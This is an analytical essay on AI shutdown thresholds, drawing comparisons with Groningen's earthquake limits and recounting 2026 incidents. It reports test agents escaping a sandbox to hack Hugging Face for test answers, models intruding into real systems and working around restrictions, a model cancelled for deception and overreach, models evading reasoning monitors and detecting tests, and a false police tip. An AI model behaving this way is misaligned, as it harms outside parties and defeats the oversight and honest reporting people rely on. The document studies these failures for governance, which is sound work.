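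There was no published threshold for how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government could act, and no published condition for ending the ban. After two weeks, the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). Access to Fable 5 returned around the end of June. The commerce secretary said the government had spent the time making sure of Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Another company would find it hard to prepare for such a test.

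The order shows that a government can have a widely used model shut down within hours. At Groningen, the yearly production limit did not fall below the level the regulator had advised until 21 months after the Zeerijp earthquake. Some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and nobody could show that they were wrong because there was no published standard for shutting down a model. Anthropic said it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

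In August, the government's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release still did not define what counted as a sufficient national risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### An alert that stopped nothing

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do, so the measurement created the danger. The following dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

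| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet against the rules | The people in charge of incident response still did not grasp the significance of the agents' coordination in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
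| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server | OpenAI took the server offline and closed the known gaps |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet another way, a day after tests had resumed | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert came at 12:03 UTC | OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
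| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its tests to the intrusion | It informed Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
| 25 July | The investigation continued | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The monitoring worked on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, but OpenAI had no limit or response rule. The staff on duty had to judge whether agents probing the company's network were a reason to stop an expensive test, and they decided they were not. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

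The restart on 7 July resembles those at Pohang and Preston New Road. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but its agents had just shown that they would look for a way out, and within a day they found another. Nobody had written down what OpenAI needed to establish, beyond fixing the last problem, before testing could resume.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it disclosed the incident on 21 July, two days after the second alert, and brought in outside investigators (OpenAI, 2026). It also paused some of its training for two weeks. No capability threshold required the pause, which was a response to harm that had already occurred.

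OpenAI has since begun writing the rules it lacked on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, how severe each is, and who may pause or end an activity. Under one new rule, in use by 18 August, automated monitoring alerts the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

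This rule is closer to a shutdown threshold than any of the company's published capability thresholds. After half an hour, the activity stops unless someone shows why it is safe to continue. Such a rule might have reversed the decision on 27 June if the monitoring system had classed the agents' behaviour as a breach. However, the rule covers only a single training run or test, and the teams that enforce it work for OpenAI. The monitoring also needs substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about a fifth of that used by the activity being monitored.

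### Astra: suspicion, pause and release in 27 days

OpenAI's Critical threshold had its first real test almost immediately. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical for cybersecurity. The company had concluded this the night before, after a few days of test results.

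OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. This was less than the halt to development that its framework prescribes at Critical. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, was also on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. In the same announcement, it judged the model's safeguards good enough for release, so a general halt never began. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning.

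OpenAI acted 25 days before it was sure, and isolated test environments, stricter access and wider monitoring were in place or being built by the time it had confirmation. The framework was useful because it led OpenAI to do this work before release. But it did not determine how long the delay would last, since OpenAI also decided what counted as enough.

OpenAI had substantial evidence for releasing Astra. The model refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without the usual safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI had not published a pass mark beforehand, so outsiders could not tell whether 91.5 percent met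 the level it had intended to require.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI relies on such monitors to catch a model that misbehaves, and the 30-minute rule can't start without an alarm. A written threshold could have set how much loss of visibility was acceptable. Instead, OpenAI weighed the loss against Astra's better behaviour and released the model.

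Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's position the same month. Anthropic had published a 186-page report arguing that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and said it was meant to give developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts lasted.

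### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Deception and overreach are particularly dangerous in a model that people leave to work alone.

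This was the strictest decision a developer made about its own product in 2026. OpenAI made it before release and gave up a launch, and nobody outside the company is known to have demanded it. Jain's phrase about the bar suggests that OpenAI had some internal standard, but the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework concern what a model can do, and none specifies how much deception is too much. The framework also requires adequate safeguards for a model as capable as Astra, and OpenAI had said in September that this included a very high standard of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developer intends. Whether GPT-6.1 met that standard was a matter of judgement.

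OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so the cancellation delayed the next Astra model by weeks but didn't end the series. That can be a good outcome if the later model is safer. Without a published limit, though, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model passed because it was safer or because the test became easier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, acknowledged that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

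### Tests that reached real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders during hacking tests. Whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment, Anthropic had mistakenly connected its models to the internet while telling them they were in a simulation. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), concludes that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

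Meta confirmed a similar intrusion in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during its own tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Mythos 5.

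The companies' capability thresholds were little help here because none specified how many real intrusions, or how serious an intrusion, should stop a testing programme. Each company made that decision after its own incident.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations rather than repair them one at a time.

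The suspension did stop the work it covered, and its scope was clear. It came ten weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure, which had already shown what an unintended internet connection could lead to. If a rule had required the company to disconnect all tests after the first confirmed intrusion, it would have had to do so in July. That would have made some tests less realistic, but Anthropic accepted the same drawback in October.

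In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where the system marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). No response rule can take effect until someone notices the event. Legal deadlines would probably not have helped, because they apply to serious incidents, and a tip marked as spam is unlikely to count as one.

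### How the promises to pause changed

The conduct of 2026 has to be read alongside the developers' own promises, which they had been rewriting since 2023.

| Date | Document | What it said about pausing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Pause development and deployment if safeguards aren't ready for the next level |
| October 2023 | UK government guidance | Set thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause |
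| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | Stop developing a model that is still Critical after safeguards |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below the threshold |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's revised framework | Halt at Critical until safeguards are specified; requirements may change if competitors release risky models |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's rewritten policy | General promise to pause removed; strictest measures become recommendations to the industry |
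| July 2026 | Anthropic's current policy | Delay a model only in certain competitive situations |

The early documents make very similar recommendations. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended setting thresholds and safeguards in advance, and being ready to stop if the safeguards were missing.

OpenAI has kept its commitment to halt at the Critical threshold through one revision of its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the changes as a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. The same revision added the clause about competitors, which weakens the framework as a commitment, although OpenAI did not cite that clause to justify releasing Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. According to Axios, the reason is that most of the text dates from 2023,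 when many of the dangers were still hypothetical.

This is a fair reason to revise a framework, but the timing is awkward because OpenAI announced the revision while it was deciding whether Astra had crossed the threshold and how to respond. The Dutch ministry also weakened Groningen's rules while the field was still in use. Anyone who revises a threshold during an emergency should at least keep the old one in force until the emergency ends.

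Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its general promise to pause. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that it relied on the now familiar argument that the world becomes less safe if one company pauses while others continue. Critics had accused Anthropic of retreating even before Opus 4 appeared. The May 2025 essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that safety policies like Anthropic's were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules to replace them.

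The argument is at least consistent with Anthropic's call in June, reported by Axios, for a global pause in AI development, which would also bind its competitors. OpenAI moved in the same direction on 30 November, when its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

But the events of 2026 weaken the case against pausing alone, at least for short pauses. OpenAI held back Astra for about four weeks and then released what it described as its most capable widely available model. It cancelled GPT-6.1 and released another version in November. OpenAI appears to have remained among the leading developers despite both delays. Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November, nine months after it had withdrawn its promise to pause. A year-long pause would be different, and nobody has tried one.

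The text of a framework has therefore been a poor guide to a company's conduct. Both companies held models back when no clear rule required it. But they could also have released the models without breaking a promise, so a competitor, a regulator or a worried employee would have had no violation to cite.

### How often a rule decided the outcome

| Case | What the rules said beforehand | What decided the outcome |
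|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger protections unless the model is clearly below the threshold | The rule |
| OpenAI and biology, June 2025 | Safeguards before releasing a High model | The rule, which OpenAI applied early |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No published limit | The government's judgement |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | No limit for stopping a test | Staff judgement, first to continue and later to stop |
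| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Halt at Critical until safeguards are specified | The rule prompted action, and OpenAI judged when it was enough |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No published limit for deception | OpenAI's judgement |
| Tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google, July–October 2026 | No published number or severity of intrusions that would end testing | Each company's judgement |
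| Anthropic's release pause, November 2026 | Mainly safeguards and reports after the threshold | Anthropic's judgement |

A rule set in advance determined the response in two of the eight cases and contributed to it in a third. In the first two, the companies had to add safeguards, which they had already prepared, and could then release their models. In the other five, people decided how to respond during or after the event.

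Judgement sometimes produced a strong response. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 went further than any published threshold required, and Anthropic's suspension covered all its internal evaluations. Judgement failed most clearly on 27 June, when the decision fell to on-call staff who had no written limit to apply and no instruction to stop if in doubt. Senior executives with public attention on them may be more willing to stop than an employee who would have to interrupt colleagues' work over an ambiguous alert, so a rule is probably most useful for employees in that position.

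Eight cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and they are not a random sample. Companies announce the safeguards they add and the models they cancel, but outsiders are much less likely to hear when a company decides it has not reached a threshold, or when staff dismiss an alert and nothing follows. The alert of 27 June became public only because of the break-in that followed.

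## What could be measured in AI as earthquakes were measured at Groningen?

KNMI's instruments recorded every Groningen earthquake above a small size, whether or not NAM wanted them to, and KNMI earned nothing from the gas. No AI indicator has all these advantages. Test results and training compute can be measured early enough to prevent harm, but the figures come mostly from developers and are only loosely related to harm. Reported incidents show actual harm, but public records are too incomplete to support a numerical limit. Near misses are the closest equivalent to small earthquakes, but outsiders seldom see them.

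| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data | When it arrives | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What a model can do under test conditions | Developers and a few government institutes | Usually before release | Weak test set-ups, tests that are too easy, models that recognise tests or cheat |
| Incident counts | Harm that somebody noticed, blamed on AI and reported | Public databases, and regulators for some kinds of AI | Days to months after the event | Media attention, growing use, duplicates |
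| Severity of one incident | Deaths, injuries, money lost | Victims, investigators, courts | After the harm, sometimes years later | Disputes over cause and damage |
| Near misses | Failures that stopped short of harm | Mostly developers and testers | Within minutes, if anyone is monitoring | Fear of blame, how hard people look |
| Training compute | Calculations used to train a model | The developer | Before training | Better algorithms, computing power added later |

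### Which incidents are missing

In 2020, the Dutch ministry set limits that were based only on earthquakes of magnitude 1.2 or more, which the monitoring network has recorded reliably for decades. The network detects many smaller earthquakes but misses others, so a count that included them could rise just because the instruments had improved. Because the record of larger earthquakes was complete, the ministry could base its limits on past activity. It set the lower limit at the average level from 2006 to 2020, according to the explanatory note in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette.

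The two best-known public records for AI both depend on news reports. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects them with software. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. The monitor also lists 5,312 hazards, events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

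The monitor's total is higher partly because it can count one event more than once if articles about it appear more than four days apart. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 that involved chatbots and self-harm. They found 77 entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

Undercounting is a much bigger problem. The same researchers estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 4 million conversations in the United States in 2025. They had to assume that all chatbots behaved like OpenAI's, so the figure could be far off. Most of these conversations probably led to no injury or news article, but a developer would still want to know if their number was rising.

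An AI incident enters a database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises AI as the cause, keeps a record and reports it, and the database then picks up the report. If half of the incidents that reached each of these five stages got through it, the database would contain about 3 percent of all incidents. Seismometers pick up an earthquake's waves whether or not anyone reports it.

The gaps are also uneven. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that the databases overrepresent large English-speaking companies. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026). *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that technical incidents without a victim attract little press coverage. This last gap is serious for a shutdown threshold,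 which would need early warnings such as an AI agent evading its controls without hurting anyone.

A database that missed a constant share of AI incidents could still reveal trends, just as a seismic network that always missed half the earthquakes would still show when their number doubled. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested whether the AI Incident Database is this consistent. They used driverless car collisions as their test case because California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days.

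Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded between zero and four driverless-car incidents a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports a month. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting didn't produce a significant correlation. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although California received at least one report every month. On average, reports in the database appeared 170 days after the incident.

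The comparison is a little unfair, because the database also covers other places and Californian companies must report even minor bumps. But anyone using the database to track collisions in California would have learned almost nothing about whether they were becoming more common.

The headline incident figures are hard to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The count may have risen because AI became more dangerous, more people used it, or journalists wrote about it more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that coverage can also fall, because individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, so the count could also fall if a few of them lost interest.

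Even aviation, which has had formal accident investigation for decades, has incomplete records. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that investigators had published a final report for only 57 percent of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023. As a partial remedy, it suggests using the overlap between independent sources to estimate how many incidents are missing. Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 30 appear in both. The second database contains half of the first one's incidents, so it probably contains about half of all incidents, which makes the total about 100. For AI, this method would give too low a total, because the two main databases draw on much of the same news and so overlap more than independent sources would.

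An AI equivalent of magnitude 1.2 would be a type of incident that somebody records every time it happens. Collisions of driverless test cars in California come close, because the law defines the event and punishes companies that don't report it. No similar public record exists for the most capable general-purpose models. A count of deaths involving AI could be incomplete because, although people rarely overlook a death, they may not know that AI played a part in it.

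The best candidates are probably events that a developer's own systems log automatically, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test environment. As *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, outsiders can't analyse reports that stay inside a company. An outside body would need access to the logs and a way to check that the company had not changed what gets logged.

### Eight incidents in a quarter

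Suppose a regulator expects four severe AI incidents per quarter and sets a limit of eight. If incidents occur independently at a steady average rate λ, the chance of exactly k incidents in a quarter follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 4, the chance of eight or more is about 5 percent. The regulator checks four times a year, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 percent. If crossing the limit shut down a major service, chance alone would shut it down about once every five years.

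If the true number of incidents doubles, λ becomes 8 and the limit is crossed in 55 percent of quarters. The rule therefore misses the doubling in 45 percent of quarters, and has about a one in five chance of missing it for half a year. If only reporting doubles, for example because a new law obliges companies to report, the chance of crossing the limit is also 55 percent, so the count alone doesn't show whether incidents or reporting increased.

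Regulators can adjust for usage by setting the limit at eight incidents for the current level of use, then raising it in proportion as use grows.

| What changes | Expected incidents per quarter | Chance of crossing a fixed limit of 8 | Chance with a limit adjusted for usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 5% | 5% |
| Incidents per use double | 8 | 55% | 55% |
| Only reporting doubles | 8 | 55% | 55% |
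| Only usage doubles | 8 | 55% | Under 1% (limit 16) |
| Usage triples, incidents rise by a factor of 1.7 | 6.8 | 37% | Practically zero (limit 24) |

The last row uses the growth rates that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for chatbots and self-harm. From 2024 to 2025, conversations in which people sought support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of these conversations with a harmful response fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent. After allowing for uncertainty in these figures, the researchers estimated only a 59 percent chance that harm per conversation fell while use grew.

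The adjustment stops a limit from penalising a product for being popular, but it doesn't correct for changes in reporting, and it can hide growing harm. In this example, the average conversation became safer while 1.6 million more conversations went badly. Groningen's limits counted earthquakes without adjusting for the amount of gas extracted. If NAM had doubled extraction and residents had suffered twice as many earthquakes, the number per cubic metre would have stayed the same. An adjusted limit can be used to judge whether a product is getting safer, but a limit on total harm should use the plain count.

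Usage is also hard to define for AI. Driverless car use can be measured in miles, but one person can run a hundred AI agents at once, and an agent may work for a minute or a week. The same record could show a rising or a falling rate depending on whether a regulator counts users, tasks or computing time.

The 5 percent figure also assumes that incidents are independent. If each flaw in a widely used model causes two incidents, the four expected incidents come from two flaws, and the chance of reaching eight rises to 14 percent. Earthquakes cluster too, and at Groningen a swarm helped cause what SodM called a false trigger. An AI rule would need to specify how to count related events. Anthropic's four test intrusions of 2026 would use up half of a limit of eight if counted separately, but an eighth if counted as one failure.

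A larger count makes these errors less likely. Suppose the regulator also counts minor incidents and expects 40 per quarter. A limit of 51 would again give false alarms in about 5 percent of quarters, but it would detect a true doubling of the incident rate more than 99 percent of the time. Groningen's trend indicators had this advantage because they included earthquakes too small to cause damage.

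### Near misses and single disasters

For AI, the equivalent of a small earthquake would be a near miss. The UK AI Security Institute describes one from its tests of a model's hacking ability. The institute had set up a task wrongly, so nobody could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure. This set off a security alert but caused no damage.

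Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. But counts of small earthquakes help estimate how often large ones occur only because the two are related in a stable way, log N = a − bM. Nobody has established such a relationship for AI. A hundred harmless attempts by a model to leave its test environment may mean that a serious attempt will soon follow, or that the safeguards are working.

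The people who know about near misses also have reasons to keep quiet. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites interviews showing that fear of blame and career worries discouraged Greek pilots from reporting incidents. An AI company has a similar reason to record fewer incidents if it expects a high count to halt its product. Better detection also raises the count, so the most careful developer can have the worst figures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes this problem in companies' reports of banned accounts, where an increase may only mean better detection.

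A second type of limit could be based on the severity of a single incident, which is harder to argue away. But AI has no severity scale as widely accepted as earthquake magnitude. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a threshold far too high for a first warning.

Below that level, estimates often conflict. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who noted that sources vary widely in how much harm they attribute to the same kinds of events. Public lists of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI was involved in an attack, even when other sources confirm that it was. As more attackers routinely use AI, it will also become harder to tell how much damage they would have done without it. A limit based on harm caused by AI could therefore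 lead to months of argument over whether anyone had crossed it, whereas KNMI could publish an earthquake's magnitude within hours.

### What capability tests can show

Capability tests, unlike incident counts, can give a warning before anyone is hurt. But they show whether a model has an ability rather than recording events, as an earthquake record does. Jackson and colleagues stress that such an ability is only a source of risk. The amount of harm also depends on who uses the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

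Test scores also lack a natural unit. *General capability* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, to IQ, because a ten-point gain need not mean the same thing at different places on the scale. One unit of earthquake magnitude, by contrast, always means the same multiple of energy. The index also has a margin of error. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored about 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could have told whether it had crossed a legal limit of 155.

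Many AI tests also become saturated, which means the best models solve nearly every task and their scores can no longer measure further improvement. Testers then have to write harder tasks, and the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. A difficult AI test may stay useful for only a year or two, whereas Groningen's earthquake counts stay comparable over decades.

The score also depends on how testers run the model. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly improve models after their initial training, partly by letting them use more computing power to work out an answer. The same model may fail a task with little computing power and solve it with more, or with better instructions and tools. A developer who wants to stay below a limit can test with a weak set-up without falsifying anything. Even an honest test can become outdated when somebody builds better tools for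 the model.

Unlike earthquakes, AI models can also react to being measured. According to Bengio and colleagues, models can distinguish tests from real use more often than before, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (December 2026) reported that OpenAI sees such test detection in its own newer models. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide an ability. Cheating can have the opposite effect, because a model that finds the answers without doing the task seems more able than it is. Because the errors can go in both directions, they are hard to correct with a simple safety margin.

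Even so, tests are useful as early warnings. If a model solves a dangerous task without cheating, it has the ability, even if the rest of the test was poor. Failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, since it might have succeeded with a better set-up. It therefore makes sense to act when tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

Tests also show trends that no single score would reveal. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems and finds extraordinarily fast progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Progress on a separate test, which measures how long a task AI can complete, sped up in the same year. *General capability* objects that the two results may share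 measurement flaws, so they aren't fully independent. Even so, a regulator would have had good reason to start preparing restrictions.

Testing can itself become unsafe. UK AISI reported in August 2026 that agents had acted against real people during one of its hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk tests in response and was able to resume most of its work by 1 October. The pause was sensible, but it meant the institute temporarily lost some of its measurements of the most dangerous abilities. KNMI did not have this problem at Groningen, because seismometers do not cause earthquakes. A rule based on test results also has to cover periods when nobody can run the tests safely.

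### Measuring what goes into a model

Training compute, the indicator in the European and Californian laws, avoids most of these problems because the model can't influence the measurement. But it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Caputo (2025) adds in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws have relied on the idea that ability comes from larger initial training runs, while companies have turned to giving models more computing power when they are used. A limit on training compute would not count that additional power.

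In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that no developer cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

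Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be, but he saw drawbacks to using it for a limit. Loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it, so developers would need a shared text that none of them had trained on.

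Developers control both compute and loss, as NAM controlled the gas wells, but AI has no independent body taking its own readings as KNMI did at Groningen. Developers could share their data with outsiders. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access to its internal data so that they can check such figures.

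Such measurements would be difficult to check if a limit depended on them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log what they use each chip for, so that outsiders can see how much goes into making models more capable. It concludes that the basic version of this method would fail if companies tried to cheat, but that stricter auditing could keep the error to around 6 percent. Companies could also label capabilities research as something else. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) therefore proposes counting doubtful work as capabilities research, even if this sometimes includes work that doesn't make models more capable.

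### When the instruments get worse

People can count near misses and unauthorised actions only if they can see what AI agents are doing. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls this monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often use a second AI model to monitor the agent's actions and written reasoning.

In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the most advanced models. The technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

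OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with a lower pretraining loss are better at reasoning without writing it down. A limit on loss would therefore also restrain hidden reasoning to some extent, which is an argument for Pachocki's proposal. But the study also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning shows, and a limit on loss would not account for this.

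Groningen's seismic network improved over time, but a record of AI incidents may become less complete as models become more capable. Suppose agents take ten unauthorised actions a month and monitors catch 80 percent of them, so the record shows eight. If the number of actions doubles to twenty and monitors catch only 40 percent, the record still shows eight, and a limit of ten recorded actions a month is not reached.

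To correct for this, someone also has to measure how much the monitors miss. UK AISI took a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests, ran it on cases people had already identified, and estimated how many it missed. Developers could regularly do the same with staged violations, and treat a fall in the share caught as a warning in itself. These checks would probably overestimate how much the monitors catch, because people can only stage or identify the kinds of misbehaviour they already know how to recognise.

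## Where does the comparison between Groningen and AI fail?

Groningen and AI differ most in what stopping achieves. Ending extraction at Groningen removed the main cause of the earthquakes there, whatever other countries did. An AI developer that stops may simply fall behind a competitor, and nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. However, AI is in some ways easier to stop than a gas field, and many of the pressures that delayed the closure also exist in AI.

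| Difference | Groningen | AI | Effect on a shutdown threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to stop | One operator under one government | Many developers in competing countries | A limit on one developer may not reduce the total danger |
| Small and large harms | Linked by a known statistical law | No established link | Nobody can calculate the right safety margin |
| Reach of the harm | One region, over decades | Possibly the whole world, possibly without warning | The stop has to come before the first serious harm |
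| Means of stopping | Valves on the wells | A switch for hosted models, nothing for downloaded ones | The limit has to apply before publication |
| Economic position | Declining field, other gas available | Growing industry, growing dependence | Stopping costs more the later it happens |
| Delay before a stop works | Months | Hours, for hosted models | The alarm can come later |
| Cost of a false alarm | Wells that stand idle too long may be lost | Some days without a service | The limit can be lower |

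### Many developers and several governments

NAM was the only company extracting gas from the field. Buyers could replace Groningen gas with gas from elsewhere, and extracting that gas couldn't cause the same earthquakes. The Netherlands could therefore close the field without other countries' cooperation and still get the whole safety benefit, even in 2022, when foreign governments wanted it to extract more.

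AI companies argue that they can't do the same. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast". The phrase, a common image for pre-commitment, refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

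This argument is strong for dangers that depend on whether anyone has a certain ability, such as designing a new pathogen, but much weaker for harm that a company's own systems cause. When OpenAI stopped its hacking tests in July 2026, no competitor's agents took over the intrusion at Hugging Face. A company can therefore get most of the benefit by binding itself to stop after a certain type of incident, but a limit on capabilities needs to cover its competitors too.

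Anthropic accepts this conclusion in its policy, which says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and judged their safety arguments. The company also wants countries to harmonise their rules, so that developers don't gain from moving to the most lenient country.

Governments have made little progress on this. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September summit. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue in November, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety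 channel*, 2026).

In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work, and that Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time. An incident channel could help after an accident, but neither government has accepted a limit on what its developers may build.

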